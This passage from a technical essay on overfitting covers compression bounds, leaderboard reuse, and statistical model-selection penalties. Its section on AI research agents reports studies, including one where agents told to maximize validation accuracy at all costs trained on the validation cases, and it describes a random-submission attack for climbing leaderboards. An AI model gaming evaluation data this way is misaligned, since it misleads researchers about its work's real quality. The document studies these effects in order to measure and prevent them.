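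On this view, the size of the hypothesis class doesn't cause overfitting, but the complexity of the individual function does matter. This is closer to the disputed Occam's razor than to the claim that overfitting comes from the complexity of the class.

### Compressing a trained network

The weighted bound can turn the preference for simple functions into a guarantee, because it gives a hypothesis with a shorter code a smaller margin. Written out at 32 bits per weight, Zhang's Inception network takes about 53 million bits. With 50,000 training cases, the margin is 19, which makes the bound worthless because an error rate can't exceed 1. A margin of 0.25 would require a version of the network that fits in about 9,000 bits, or one bit for every 183 weights.

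Compression on that scale is possible only if the network has learned a pattern. A list of 50,000 random labels in ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, and almost none of these lists can be written in fewer. A network that reproduces the list therefore needs at least about that many bits, which gives a margin above 1. The compressed length, like the number of guesses, depends on the labels, so it can be small for photographs with their true labels but must be large for random labels.

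In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained informative limits for image classifiers in this way, using a more refined version of the bound, and they later extended the approach to language models. The guarantee covers the compressed network, whose predictions may differ from the original's. It shows that the compressed network generalizes but doesn't explain how gradient descent found a network that compresses so well.

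### Whether simplicity explains anything

Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that a preference for simple functions explains why neural networks generalize. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single function to a small gap between training error and error on new data, as VC bounds do for a simple class of functions. In their view, calling a low norm or a short description "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the problem look like an established principle.

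Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that compression bounds apply to individual networks, but object that the bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible in the chosen code. Lotfi's group justified expecting this by pointing to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this assumption needs an explanation, and they consider several. The world may be simple, though they find this hard to believe as a general claim. People may also collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in it, or the assumption may hold only in particular fields.

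The objection is stronger against the explanation than against the guarantee. Someone who compresses a network to 9,000 bits, in a code fixed beforehand, can rely on the margin without assuming that the world is simple, and so can someone whose guess-and-check program succeeds within a million draws. We need that assumption to predict such a short code or early success, and to explain why it occurred.

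The guarantee also does not require the preferred functions to be simple, for the reason Pearl gave about small languages. It depends on what share of random draws from the architecture are functions that fit the data. Simplicity helps when simple functions can solve the problem.

Nobody can yet measure the corresponding share for networks trained by gradient descent. Each step depends on the data, so the number of steps can't replace N in the guess-and-check formula. Peleg and Hein's results also show that gradient descent reaches some perfect fits more often than others, and that on their images it tended to reach better ones than random guessing did. They found that it tends to reach networks whose decision boundaries lie further from the training images, and that this tendency grows as networks widen.

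## Reused test sets and AI research agents

A trained network tested on held-out data counts as a single hypothesis, even if it has billions of weights, because training fitted those weights to other cases and they can't reflect accidents in the held-out set. If a team compares k networks that it fixed before seeing any held-out scores, the finite-class bound applies with |H| = k. On n = 4,000 held-out cases, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.9 percentage points for one network, 3.5 for a thousand and 4.6 for a million. Held-out data therefore let us increase the number of hypotheses compared without changing their complexity, which was hard to do in the experiments with trees and rules.

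The bound assumes that nobody uses earlier scores to design later models, but almost everyone does. In the worst case, this makes the inflation grow like √(k/n) instead of √(ln k / n).

### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

The website Kaggle hosts machine learning competitions. Participants submit predicted labels for a test set whose true labels the host withholds. The host scores each submission on one part of the test set and shows the result on a public leaderboard. The rest of the test set determines the final ranking.

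Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how to climb the public leaderboard without looking at the data. A participant submits k lists of random yes-or-no labels, notes which ones score at least 50%, and then submits the majority vote of those lists. With 4,000 labels behind the public leaderboard, the expected public scores are:

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote |
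|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% |
| 16,000 | 53.1% | 87.0% |

The vote is still right only half the time on cases outside the public set. It does well on the public cases because a list that scores above 50% agrees with their hidden labels slightly more often than chance, about 50.6% of the time on average. Correct votes therefore tend to slightly outnumber wrong ones on each public case, and these small advantages add up. When k is well below n, the vote's accuracy on the public cases exceeds 50% by about 0.22·√(k/n).

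The final vote is a list of labels like any other submission, so it is no more complex than the random lists. The number of submissions doesn't explain its score either. Counting 1,001 submissions gives a margin of 3.5 points, but the vote's public score is inflated by 11 points. As with the greedy programs, a valid bound has to count every hypothesis the search could have reached, not just the ones it visited. Here that means counting the final votes the participant could have submitted. Each of the k scores determines whether one list is included in the vote, so there are up to 2^k possible votes. Putting 2^k into the bound replaces ln k with k·ln 2, which gives the √(k/n) rate. For a thousand lists, the margin is then 29 points.

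### Revealing less about each score

The attack needs a fairly precise score for every list. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives participants less information. If a submission beats the participant's previous best by at least a fixed step η, the host publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the participant sees the old best score again.

The proof bounds the number of different feedback sequences a participant could see. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the leading score can improve at most about 1/η times. Listing which submissions improved it, and to what score, takes about (1/η + 2)·log₂(4k/η) bits. This limits how many different submissions the participant could ever make, so a union bound can cover them all. With the best choice of η, the error of the leading score grows no faster than (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). No method can guarantee an error that grows more slowly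 than √(ln k / n), even for submissions fixed in advance.

This guarantee is weak for ordinary competitions. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 labels, it allows an error of about 22 points, twice the error that the voting attack causes when the host publishes exact scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) estimates that limiting the error to one point would require a million labels. It also notes that a participant can defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for each submission. But it reports no efficient attack that causes as large an error as the guarantee allows, so the Ladder may work better than the theory suggests.

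The practical version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder replaces the fixed step with a rough significance test. Even without the test, only seven or eight of 1,000 random lists would set a new record on average, so an attacker has few lists to combine. In their simulation, the leading score was inflated no more than expected from picking the luckiest of k random lists. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a more aggressive attack that can still severely overfit the Ladder when the test set is small, because the host still reveals the best score so far.

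Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable submissions. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's exact scores, and the differences among the top ten were not statistically significant. The original competition had shown little overfitting, so this test shows only that the Ladder did no harm.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) considers an analyst who wants to check many ideas on the same held-out set. The experiment uses 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by coin toss. The analyst keeps an attribute only if its correlation with the label has the same sign and is at least 0.01 in magnitude in both sets. Of the attributes kept, the 500 with the strongest training correlations then vote on each prediction.

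Even when every attribute is checked on held-out data, about one useless attribute in twenty passes. Those that pass have an average chance correlation of about 0.015 in the held-out set. When 500 of them vote, the classifier scores 63% on both the training and held-out sets, although no classifier can beat 50% on new cases. The vote works the same way as voting with random lists.

Their solution, the *reusable holdout*, puts a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out data. For each question, the program compares the average on the training set with the average on the held-out set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, which has a little random noise added, the program returns the training average. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average with noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times.

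In the experiment, the threshold was 0.04, while chance differences between the two sets were typically about 0.014. The analyst therefore nearly always got the training figure and learned very little about chance patterns in the held-out set, which prevented the overfitting. In a second experiment, which had twenty useful attributes, the analyst still found a good classifier. Dwork and colleagues used less cautious settings than their proof requires.

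The number of questions the program can answer safely grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but only if few of them use up the budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses the program can handle grows only with the square of the set's size.

Dwork and colleagues also prove a simpler result. If an analyst has seen k bits of feedback from the data, the probability that the next analysis gives a misleading result is at most 2^k times what it would be on fresh data. They compare this to Occam's razor, but the bound depends on the length of the feedback, whatever the size of the model. So a huge network chosen with one bit of held-out feedback has a tighter guarantee than a one-line rule chosen with a thousand bits.

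### What happened to heavily reused benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been testing image classifiers for almost a decade on the same two sets of photographs, the test set of CIFAR-10 and the validation set of ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. If the worst-case theory described ordinary research, many of the reported gains should have been illusory.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures to collect 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error was only about one point either way, so it can't explain these drops.

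The drops could come from overfitting to the old test images or from the new images being harder. To tell these apart, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Newer models had more opportunity to adapt to the old images, so if adaptation caused the drop, their advantage should shrink on new ones. Instead it grew:

| | Original test images | New test images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
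| ImageNet: best model on the original images | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| *Difference* | *26.4 points* | *28.2 points* |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10: best model on the original images | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| *Difference* | *12.8 points* | *22.4 points* |

The ranking of the models also stayed almost the same. When Recht and colleagues used only the easiest of the new images they had collected, the accuracies almost exactly matched those on the original ImageNet test set, which supports the explanation that the new test set was harder. The comparison can't rule out a small amount of overfitting common to all the models, because that would lower every score without changing the differences between models.

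Kaggle competitions avoid this problem because the host usually splits one test set at random into public and private parts. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had unusually large average gaps between the two scores. Of these five, one had a split that wasn't properly random, three had very small test sets, and one had data from only seven people.

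The best submissions showed signs of mild overfitting. Gaps between public and private scores were statistically significant more often for the top 10% of submissions than for participants' first attempts. In one insurance competition with 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public test cases, public accuracy among the top submissions was about one point too high, which is also about the margin for submissions fixed in advance. Voting with that many random lists, on that many yes-or-no labels, would inflate the score by about 14 points. The real competition was therefore much closer to the √(ln k / n) rate than to the √(k/n) rate.

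### Why researchers overfit less than an attacker

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) suggest that the models people compare are too similar to give many independent chances of a lucky score. They examined 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

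For models with the average accuracy of these 66, the ordinary union bound guarantees with 95% confidence that accuracies measured on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are within one point of the true ones for up to 257,397 models. Taking similarity between pairs of models into account raises this number about fourfold without extra assumptions. This is a modest improvement, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models and so becomes only about 4% narrower for a given number. With the further assumption that models err independently on all images except an easy group, the number rises to about 100 million. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that real models don't exactly satisfy this assumption, though they think the violation probably makes their estimate too low.

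Large differences in quality between models probably also limit how much selecting the best one inflates its score. For a model with 76% accuracy, the noise in a score on 50,000 images has a standard deviation of about 0.19 points. If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, the earlier formula for normally distributed merit and noise implies that the top score among a thousand models is inflated by only about 0.02 points. If that standard deviation is just 0.1 points, as it might be when a team fine-tunes one design, the inflation is about half a point.

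Researchers also rarely use their scores the way an attacker would. An attacker learns from every above-average list, but a researcher who only checks whether a new model clearly beats the old best ignores most of the feedback. Blum and Hardt point out that such a researcher is in effect following the Ladder, even if the host publishes exact scores.

Small validation sets and narrow choices can still lead to overfitting. Lennart Schneider, Bernd Bischl and Matthias Feurer (2025) reanalysed many experiments in which programs tuned the settings of a learning method, and found that overfitting from tuning was common but usually mild. In some cases, however, the chosen settings did worse on new data than the defaults or the first settings tried. This is oversearching, because stopping sooner would have given a better result.

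### Testing in private and publishing the best

The Kaggle record also depends on basing the final ranking on data that nobody has yet used for feedback, which some leaderboards don't do. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote on which of two anonymous language models gave the better answer, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model there and publish only the score they preferred. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

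Publishing only the best of several privately tested versions can inflate scores even if no company uses the results to design its next version. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores vary independently, the best score will be about two standard errors too high on average. If the versions differ in quality, the company probably also picks a better one, so private testing can help users while misleading them about the model's score. The host could remove the inflation by scoring the released version only on votes collected after the company chose it. Publishing every result would also help, because readers could see how much the versions varied.

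### When an AI agent picks its best attempt

AI research agents do the same kind of selection automatically. They use a language model to write a program that trains a model, then check the score and try to improve the program, often many times. *MLE-bench* tests these agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions and awards medals based on how they would have ranked against the human participants.

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) studied agents on MLE-bench lite, a 22-competition subset of MLE-bench. The agents estimated each solution's accuracy by cross-validation on the training data and submitted the one with the highest validation score. Over a 24-hour run, one agent's validation scores kept rising while its actual medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

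To see where the loss occurred, Toledo and colleagues let the agents use test scores, which they would not normally have. Choosing only the final solution by test score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points according to the paper's introduction, or 9 to 11.6 in its detailed results. They then let the agents use test scores throughout the search as well:

| Search method | Gain from test scores at every stage | Share of this gain from the final choice alone |
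|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search, which also explores less promising solutions | 9.4 points | all |
| Evolutionary search, which modifies and combines solutions | 12.4 points | all |
| Greedy search, two versions | 15 and 16.6 points | more than 60% |

With the first two methods, the agents had already found solutions as good as those they would have found using test scores, but did not pick them. One would expect this if luck in the validation scores affected the final choice.

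However, the 9 to 13 points overstate the harm from overfitting, because choosing by test score also benefits from luck in the test set. Suppose an agent has three equally good solutions, each with an independent 40% chance of a medal. Choosing without seeing the test scores wins a medal 40% of the time, but choosing by test score wins one 78% of the time, even though there was no overfitting. Holte's one-attribute rules had the same problem when he selected them by their test scores. Toledo and colleagues also found that submitting the three solutions with the best validation scores, and counting the best result, raised the medal rate by about 10 points, but part of that gain likewise comes from having three chances.

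### Noise or memorization?

Many of the same researchers then built a system to find out why long searches had stopped helping. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) split the labelled data once, at random, into three parts. Agents trained models on 80% of the data. A separate program scored every solution on another 10% and showed the agents only the score. After the search ended, the system used the last 10% to choose the final solution. The agents never saw the labels in either 10%.

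The researchers tested this on 30 competitions from MLE-bench, removing one component of the system at a time. The figures are average percentile ranks on the human leaderboards, with standard errors of about 3.4 to 4.3 points:

| Version of the system | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents choose their own validation data and report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
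| Agents start afresh each time instead of building on earlier solutions | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Two further days of search brought no improvement when agents scored their own work, but results kept improving when the evaluation data was fixed and hidden. In the paper's text, the new evaluation's benefit is 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, slightly less than the differences in the table.

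Hambardzumyan and colleagues then checked whether the agents had overfitted to the data that guided the search. If the agents had, choosing the final solution by its score on those data should have given worse test results as the search went on. Test results kept improving, and choosing the solution by its score on the untouched data made only a marginal difference. The researchers concluded that "evaluation noise", rather than memorization of the data, had caused the overfitting in earlier work.

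This conclusion is partly compatible with the search explanation. Noise in a score does lasting harm only when someone uses that score to choose between solutions. The paper describes inferior solutions surviving because they got a favourable split of the data, and according to the search explanation, overfitting comes from keeping the candidates with the luckiest scores. The experiment does count against the idea that agents gradually adapted their solutions to one set of validation cases.

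Scoring every candidate on the same validation cases can help without reducing the number of candidates, because their scores are then more strongly correlated. Suppose true merit has a standard deviation of 1 point, noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the system compares 100 solutions. If the noise is independent, the winner is on average 1.1 points better than a typical solution, and its score is inflated by 4.5 points. If the noise has a correlation of 0.9 between solutions, the winner is on average 2.1 points better, and its score is inflated by only about 0.8 points.

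Neither case explains why results would stop improving or get worse during a longer search. In the normal model, more candidates from the same pool always raise the winner's expected merit. Bugs are a more plausible cause. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe one in an agent's evaluation code that produced a perfect validation score regardless of the data, which ended further progress. If one solution in a hundred has such a bug, the chance that the search has found at least one is 63% after 100 solutions and over 99% after 500. A system that keeps the highest-scoring solution will then keep the broken one, so a longer search does harm when a few scores are far too high.

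We can't tell from the experiment how much each of these causes contributed, because removing the new evaluation simultaneously changed who calculated the scores, whether the validation cases stayed the same, whether the agents could see the labels, and whether separate data determined the final choice. A run in which an outside program scored every solution correctly, but on a different random split each time, would isolate the effect of uneven luck.

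The last row of the table compares agents that started afresh each time with agents that built on earlier solutions. Starting afresh makes no use of earlier scores, so it is safer according to the theory of adaptive reuse. Yet after 72 hours, the agents that started afresh were nearly 11 points behind. At least for searches of this length, the benefit of learning from feedback was evidently much greater than any harm from adapting to the validation cases. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

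### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) directly tests how much information about the validation data an agent's success depends on. One agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus, used validation scores to search for a good model. A second agent condensed the first agent's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent then tried to reproduce the result from the prompt and the training data, without access to the validation data or the first agent's code.

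The experiment covered eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. At 38 of the 41 points where the first agent had improved on its previous best, the third agent came within 5% of that result or beat it. With an empty prompt, the third agent matched only the first agent's earliest attempts, so the prompt contained useful information. One language modelling strategy still worked when cut to 16 tokens but did much worse at 8.

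These descriptions are short because both agents have extensive prior knowledge of machine learning. Naming a standard design and a few settings is enough to specify a network with millions of weights. The guarantee holds as long as that prior knowledge doesn't include the validation data, which might have been in a language model's training data. Bertran and colleagues think such overlap is unlikely to explain their results but don't rule it out.

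They also tested a version of the Ladder in which the agent learned only whether each new model had beaten the previous best, which is one bit per submission. On all eight tasks, agents with this feedback did at least as well on separate test data as agents that saw the full scores. With at most 50 submissions and 7 improvements, about 14 million sequences of feedback could lead to the seventh improvement. On 5,000 validation cases, this gives a margin of 4.7 points, and a sharper bound for classification roughly halves it when accuracy is high. The observed gaps on the five classification tasks were between 0 and 1.9 points.

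Bertran and colleagues see their results as support for an explanation based on description length. The short description is of the *strategy*, and we can infer little from it about the complexity of the trained network. A short description also limits how many strategies the validation data could have selected, so the same result fits the search explanation, provided we count the strategies the agent could have reached.

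To check that the test could fail, the researchers gave agents the validation cases and told them to maximize validation accuracy at all costs. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate test data. An agent working from a 128-token prompt failed to reproduce the validation result at all 38 of these points and at 6 of the other 64. But the original agents had often overfitted by training on the validation cases, so the check shows that short prompts don't transmit memorized data. It is weaker evidence about luck in choosing between strategies.

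A short prompt can carry that kind of luck. Recording which of a thousand strategies scored best takes only about ten bits, and a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold more than sixteen. If the chosen strategy happens to suit the validation cases, an agent that follows it may get the same lucky score. Success with 32 tokens is therefore good evidence against the large inflation that the voting attack produces, but not against the smaller inflation from picking the best of many. On 5,000 cases, the margin for the best of a thousand strategies fixed in advance is about 3 points. Only scores on data that played no part in the choice can show how much of that margin is actual inflation.

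## When a complexity penalty is the right remedy

Analysts who can't spare data for a final check often use a formula to correct the training score. The formula adds a penalty that grows with the model's complexity, on the assumption that training scores overestimate how good complex models are by a predictable amount. If part of that overestimate comes from comparing many models, the penalty removes that part only when complexity increases with the number of comparisons.

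### What AIC and BIC charge for

The two best-known formulas are the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. Both start from the likelihood L, the probability of the data under the fitted model, and add a charge for each of the k fitted parameters:

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

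The analyst picks the model with the lowest AIC or BIC. In linear regression with known noise variance s², −2 ln L is the summed squared training error divided by s², plus a constant. Adding a predictor therefore improves the AIC if it lowers the summed squared error divided by s² by more than 2, and improves the BIC if it lowers it by more than ln n.

The 2 in AIC comes from the gap formula for regression. A coefficient on a predictor chosen in advance uses one effective degree of freedom, which widens the gap by 2s²/n per case, or by 2 when we sum over the cases and divide by s². So AIC gives the right correction, on average, for a model specified in advance.

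Neither formula includes the number of predictors the analyst tried. Suppose there are 1,000 cases and 1,000 candidate predictors, all of them noise and exactly uncorrelated. Adding any one of them to the model lowers the summed error by an amount that follows a chi-square distribution with a mean of 1. The last row of the table shows the *risk inflation criterion*, proposed by Dean Foster and Edward George in 1994, which adds a penalty of 2 ln p for each predictor in the model, where p is the number of candidates.

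| Criterion | Charge per predictor | Chance that a given noise predictor passes | Noise predictors accepted, on average | Chance of accepting at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2 | 15.7% | 157 | practically 1 |
| BIC | 6.9 | 0.86% | 8.6 | above 0.999 |
| Risk inflation criterion | 13.8 | 0.02% | 0.2 | 0.18 |

The best of the 1,000 predictors lowers the summed error by about 12 on average, so AIC and BIC nearly always accept it. A regression on that one predictor has about 12 effective degrees of freedom, so correcting its training error would require a penalty of about 24, whereas AIC adds 2. A penalty of 24 would be far too large if one predictor had a strong real effect and was selected in almost every sample, because the search would then add almost no degrees of freedom.

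BIC does better than AIC here because its penalty per predictor grows with the amount of data. With a million cases and the same 1,000 candidates, the BIC penalty would also be 13.8, and it would exclude noise as well as the risk inflation criterion does. With 100 cases the penalty would be 4.6, and each noise predictor would have a 3% chance of passing. BIC therefore protects against a wide search when cases greatly outnumber candidates, although its formula has no term for the search.

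### Paying to name a variable

The risk inflation criterion bases its penalty on the number of candidates. This penalty can naturally be interpreted in terms of description length, the basis of Jorma Rissanen's *minimum description length* (MDL) principle. In its simplest form, MDL picks the model that minimizes the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the outcomes using the model.

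Each bit adds 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, to the penalty on the table's scale. Writing a coefficient as precisely as 1,000 cases justify takes about ½ log₂ 1,000 ≈ 5 bits, which adds 6.9, the BIC penalty. Naming one predictor out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, which adds 13.8, the penalty in the risk inflation criterion. Encoding both the name and the coefficient gives a penalty of 20.7, which reduces the chance of accepting any of the 1,000 noise predictors to about 0.5%. The extended BIC, which Jiahua Chen and Zehua Chen proposed in 2008, applies the same total penalty to a first predictor at its strictest setting.

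MDL thus corrects for search only if the code specifies which variables were chosen as well as their coefficients. An analyst who encodes only the coefficients is in effect using BIC, which does not penalize the choice of variables.

In *Robust subgroup discovery*, Proença, Grünwald and colleagues (2021) built a code of the second kind. Their program looks for groups whose outcomes differ from the rest of the data, such as heavy cars with high fuel consumption, which cost more than other cars. The code uses log₂ C(m, k) bits to name the k variables that describe a group, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables from the m available. Naming two variables out of 17 takes 7.1 bits. The code uses further bits for the conditions, with more for a variable that has many categories, because it offers more chances of a spurious association. They show that each step of their search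 amounts to a Bayesian test of the new group minus a penalty for testing many hypotheses.

The program finds its groups by beam search, but the penalty doesn't depend on the beam's width. It accounts for the descriptions the program could have reached, as a valid error bound also must. On 54 datasets, the program generalized better than earlier methods and returned smaller lists. Because the lists were smaller, it is hard to attribute the improvement to the correction for search alone, as it was with Domingos's adjusted rule learner.

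The number of bits needed to name a model's variables doesn't always rise with the model's size. Naming 50 variables out of 100 takes about 96 bits, but a model that uses all 100 needs none, because there is only one such set. Tibshirani's degrees of freedom for search also rise and then fall as the chosen subset grows. A penalty that counts alternatives can therefore add less for selection when the model is larger, though it still adds something for every coefficient.

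### Correcting the comparison

An analyst can work out how high the best of many scores would be by luck, instead of penalizing each model for its complexity. Jensen and Cohen discussed four remedies of this kind in 2000: fresh data, cross-validation, randomization tests and the Bonferroni adjustment.

The Bonferroni adjustment multiplies the best candidate's p-value by the number of candidates. At the top of the lender's tree, with ten useless questions and a 5% test, the best question passes 40% of the time. With the adjustment, it has to pass a 0.5% test, and the chance of a false split falls to 5%.

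The adjustment also addresses the program's bias toward attributes that it can split in many ways. Suppose the best of thirty income splits has a chi-square score of 8, and the single split on home ownership has a score of 5. The income split has a p-value of 0.0047, compared with 0.025 for home ownership. Multiplying the income p-value by thirty raises it to 0.14, so the program should split on home ownership.

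However, thirty income splits are far from independent. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.9, the Bonferroni-adjusted test allows a false split only about 1% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A chi-square threshold of about 6.4 would give 5%, but the Bonferroni threshold is 9.9, so the program rejects real effects that score between the two.

A randomization test avoids this problem. The lender shuffles the default labels among the 1,000 borrowers, which breaks any link between borrowers' facts and their defaults, then reruns the whole search and records the best score. After a thousand shuffles, the lender accepts the winner from the real data only if it beats 95% of the recorded scores. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the borrowers' facts, so the correlations between income splits are preserved, and nobody has to count candidates. Repeating the search takes computing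 time, however. And because the shuffled data contain no link between facts and defaults, a significant winner shows only that something predicts default. The lender needs further tests to learn whether a second question adds anything to the first.

Error measured on fresh data needs no adjustment. Cross-validation approximates a test on fresh data, but only if the program repeats the entire search for each fold. If Freedman had screened his fifty predictors on all 100 rows and cross-validated only the final regression, the held-out rows would already have influenced which predictors he kept.

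### Pruning and the size of the dataset

Tree programs usually limit complexity by pruning, which removes branches from a fully grown tree. They choose which branches to remove using a significance test, a corrected estimate of error or a description length. Jensen observed that most of the common methods ignore how many subtrees the program examined. His *Bonferroni pruning* adjusts the significance test at each node for that number. He and Matthew Schmill reported in 1997 that, on artificial and real datasets, it produced smaller trees that were at least as accurate as those from other common methods.

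This is good evidence that the other methods leave in branches that reflect chance, which is overfitting in Jensen's sense. It is weaker evidence of overfitting in Domingos's sense, because if a program can remove many useless branches and keep about the same accuracy, those branches were doing little harm to predictions.

Tim Oates and Jensen also found that tree size and accuracy could vary separately. In experiments with 19 datasets and five pruning methods, trees often grew in proportion to the training set, even when the larger trees were not significantly more accurate. Discarding training cases at random often gave much smaller trees that predicted equally well.

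In 1998, Oates and Jensen traced the survival of useless branches in decision trees to the order in which pruning proceeds. A typical program starts at the bottom of the tree, where each branch has few cases, and keeps some useless branches that fit those cases by chance. Higher up, it compares a single leaf with a subtree that contains those branches. The comparison favors the subtree, even though there are now plenty of cases to judge it properly. Their solution was a randomization test, which, unlike a fixed penalty per leaf, accounts for the luck already built into the subtree.

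### Penalties compared with held-out data

Held-out data correct for both fitting and searching but leave fewer examples for training. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997) tested whether penalties do better than held-out data on a problem with a known answer, in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*. Inputs were points between 0 and 1, and the true rule divided that range into 100 equal segments with alternating labels. For each number d, the program found the rule with the fewest training errors among all rules that switch labels at most d times. With 2,000 examples and a fifth of the labels flipped, true error was lowest when d was near 100.

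One of the penalties was a version of Vapnik's Guaranteed Risk Minimization, which is based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. The original formula includes a logarithmic factor to guard against the worst case, and Kearns and colleagues dropped it because it made the method uncompetitive. A calculation with their formulas shows why. Consider a rule with 100 switches that gets 20% of the noisy labels wrong, and a nearly useless rule with one switch that gets about half of them wrong:

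| Rule | Training error | Total with the logarithmic factor | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 switches | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 1 switch | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The method picks the lowest total, so the original formula selects the useless rule. A formula can give a correct upper limit on the true error and still be a poor guide for choosing a model, because the limit gets looser as complexity grows.

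Kearns and colleagues found that no method was best in every situation, and that multiplying the penalties by a constant could not change this. They also proved that for any penalty of this type, there are two kinds of problem where the penalty leads to a large error on at least one, while using a held-out set works well on both.

The weakness of such a penalty is that it uses only each candidate's training error and complexity. Two lenders might both find a training error of 20% for "nobody defaults" and 12% for their best three-level tree. The first lender's tree reflects a real pattern and has a true error of 14%, while the second's beats the baseline on the training data mostly by luck and has a true error of 23%. Any formula based only on training error and complexity makes the same choice for both lenders, so it is wrong for one of them. Testing the trees on a few hundred held-out loans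 would probably distinguish the two cases.

Holding out data can also increase error, but Kearns and colleagues showed that it adds at most two terms to the error compared with any other method. The first comes from noise in the held-out scores and shrinks as the held-out share grows. The second comes from having less data to train on, and is large only if the program's error drops suddenly between the reduced training set and the full one.

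### The Bayesian Occam factor

In Bayesian statistics, a complexity penalty arises automatically. Suppose the investor who watches an adviser for 14 days compares two hypotheses. The first is that the adviser predicts by tossing a coin, so any sequence of right and wrong predictions has probability 1/16,384. The second is that the adviser is right with some fixed probability q, and the investor considers every q from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand.

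The adviser gets 11 days right. At the best-fitting value, q = 11/14, the observed sequence has a probability of about 1/1,443, so the flexible hypothesis fits about 11 times better than the coin. But the investor did not name 11/14 in advance. Averaged over all values of q, the probability is

11! · 3! / 15! = 1/5,460

The average probability is only three times the coin's. Dividing it by the probability at the best-fitting q gives the *Occam factor*, here 0.26. The factor is below 1 because the flexible hypothesis spreads its prior probability over many values of q that fit badly. If the adviser had been right on 7 days, the coin's probability would have been about three times the average.

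As Proença and colleagues note, BIC approximates this kind of comparison when there are many cases and the prior is smooth. The approximation is close even with 14 days. The better fit improves BIC by 4.86, the penalty for q is ln 14 = 2.64, and the difference again favors the flexible hypothesis by a factor of three.

The factor depends on what the investor believed at the start. An investor who rules out advisers worse than a coin, and considers all values of q between 0.5 and 1 equally likely, gets a ratio of 5.9 instead of 3. The hypothesis still has one parameter, so the number of parameters doesn't explain the change.

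The Occam factor also doesn't correct for choosing the best adviser out of thirty, so the prior has to. Consider the hypothesis that exactly one of the thirty has an unknown q while the rest toss coins, and that each is equally likely to be the exception. The support for this hypothesis is the average of the thirty ratios. The winner's ratio is 3, and coin-tossers who get no more than 11 days right have an average ratio of about 0.8. If the other 29 records are typical, the overall ratio is about 0.9, so the data give no reason to think that any of the thirty has skill. The Bayesian calculation corrects for adjusting q and for picking the adviser in the same way, by averaging over the alternatives.

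### Schaffer's case for leaving trees unpruned

If a penalty expresses a belief, it should do harm where the belief is false. Schaffer (1993), in *Overfitting Avoidance as Bias*, showed this with trees learned from 50 cases, each with five yes-or-no attributes and a label that noise sometimes flipped. One program always kept the fully grown tree. The other used cross-validation to decide how far to prune it, if at all. He ran 25 trials for each target and compared the programs on the trials where their accuracies differed:

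| Target | Labels flipped | Trials that differed | Pruning program better | Accuracy, unpruned | Accuracy, pruning program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 10% | 18 | 18 | 82.4% | 90.0% |
| A₁, or both A₂ and A₃ | 10% | 17 | 16 | 79.6% | 85.4% |
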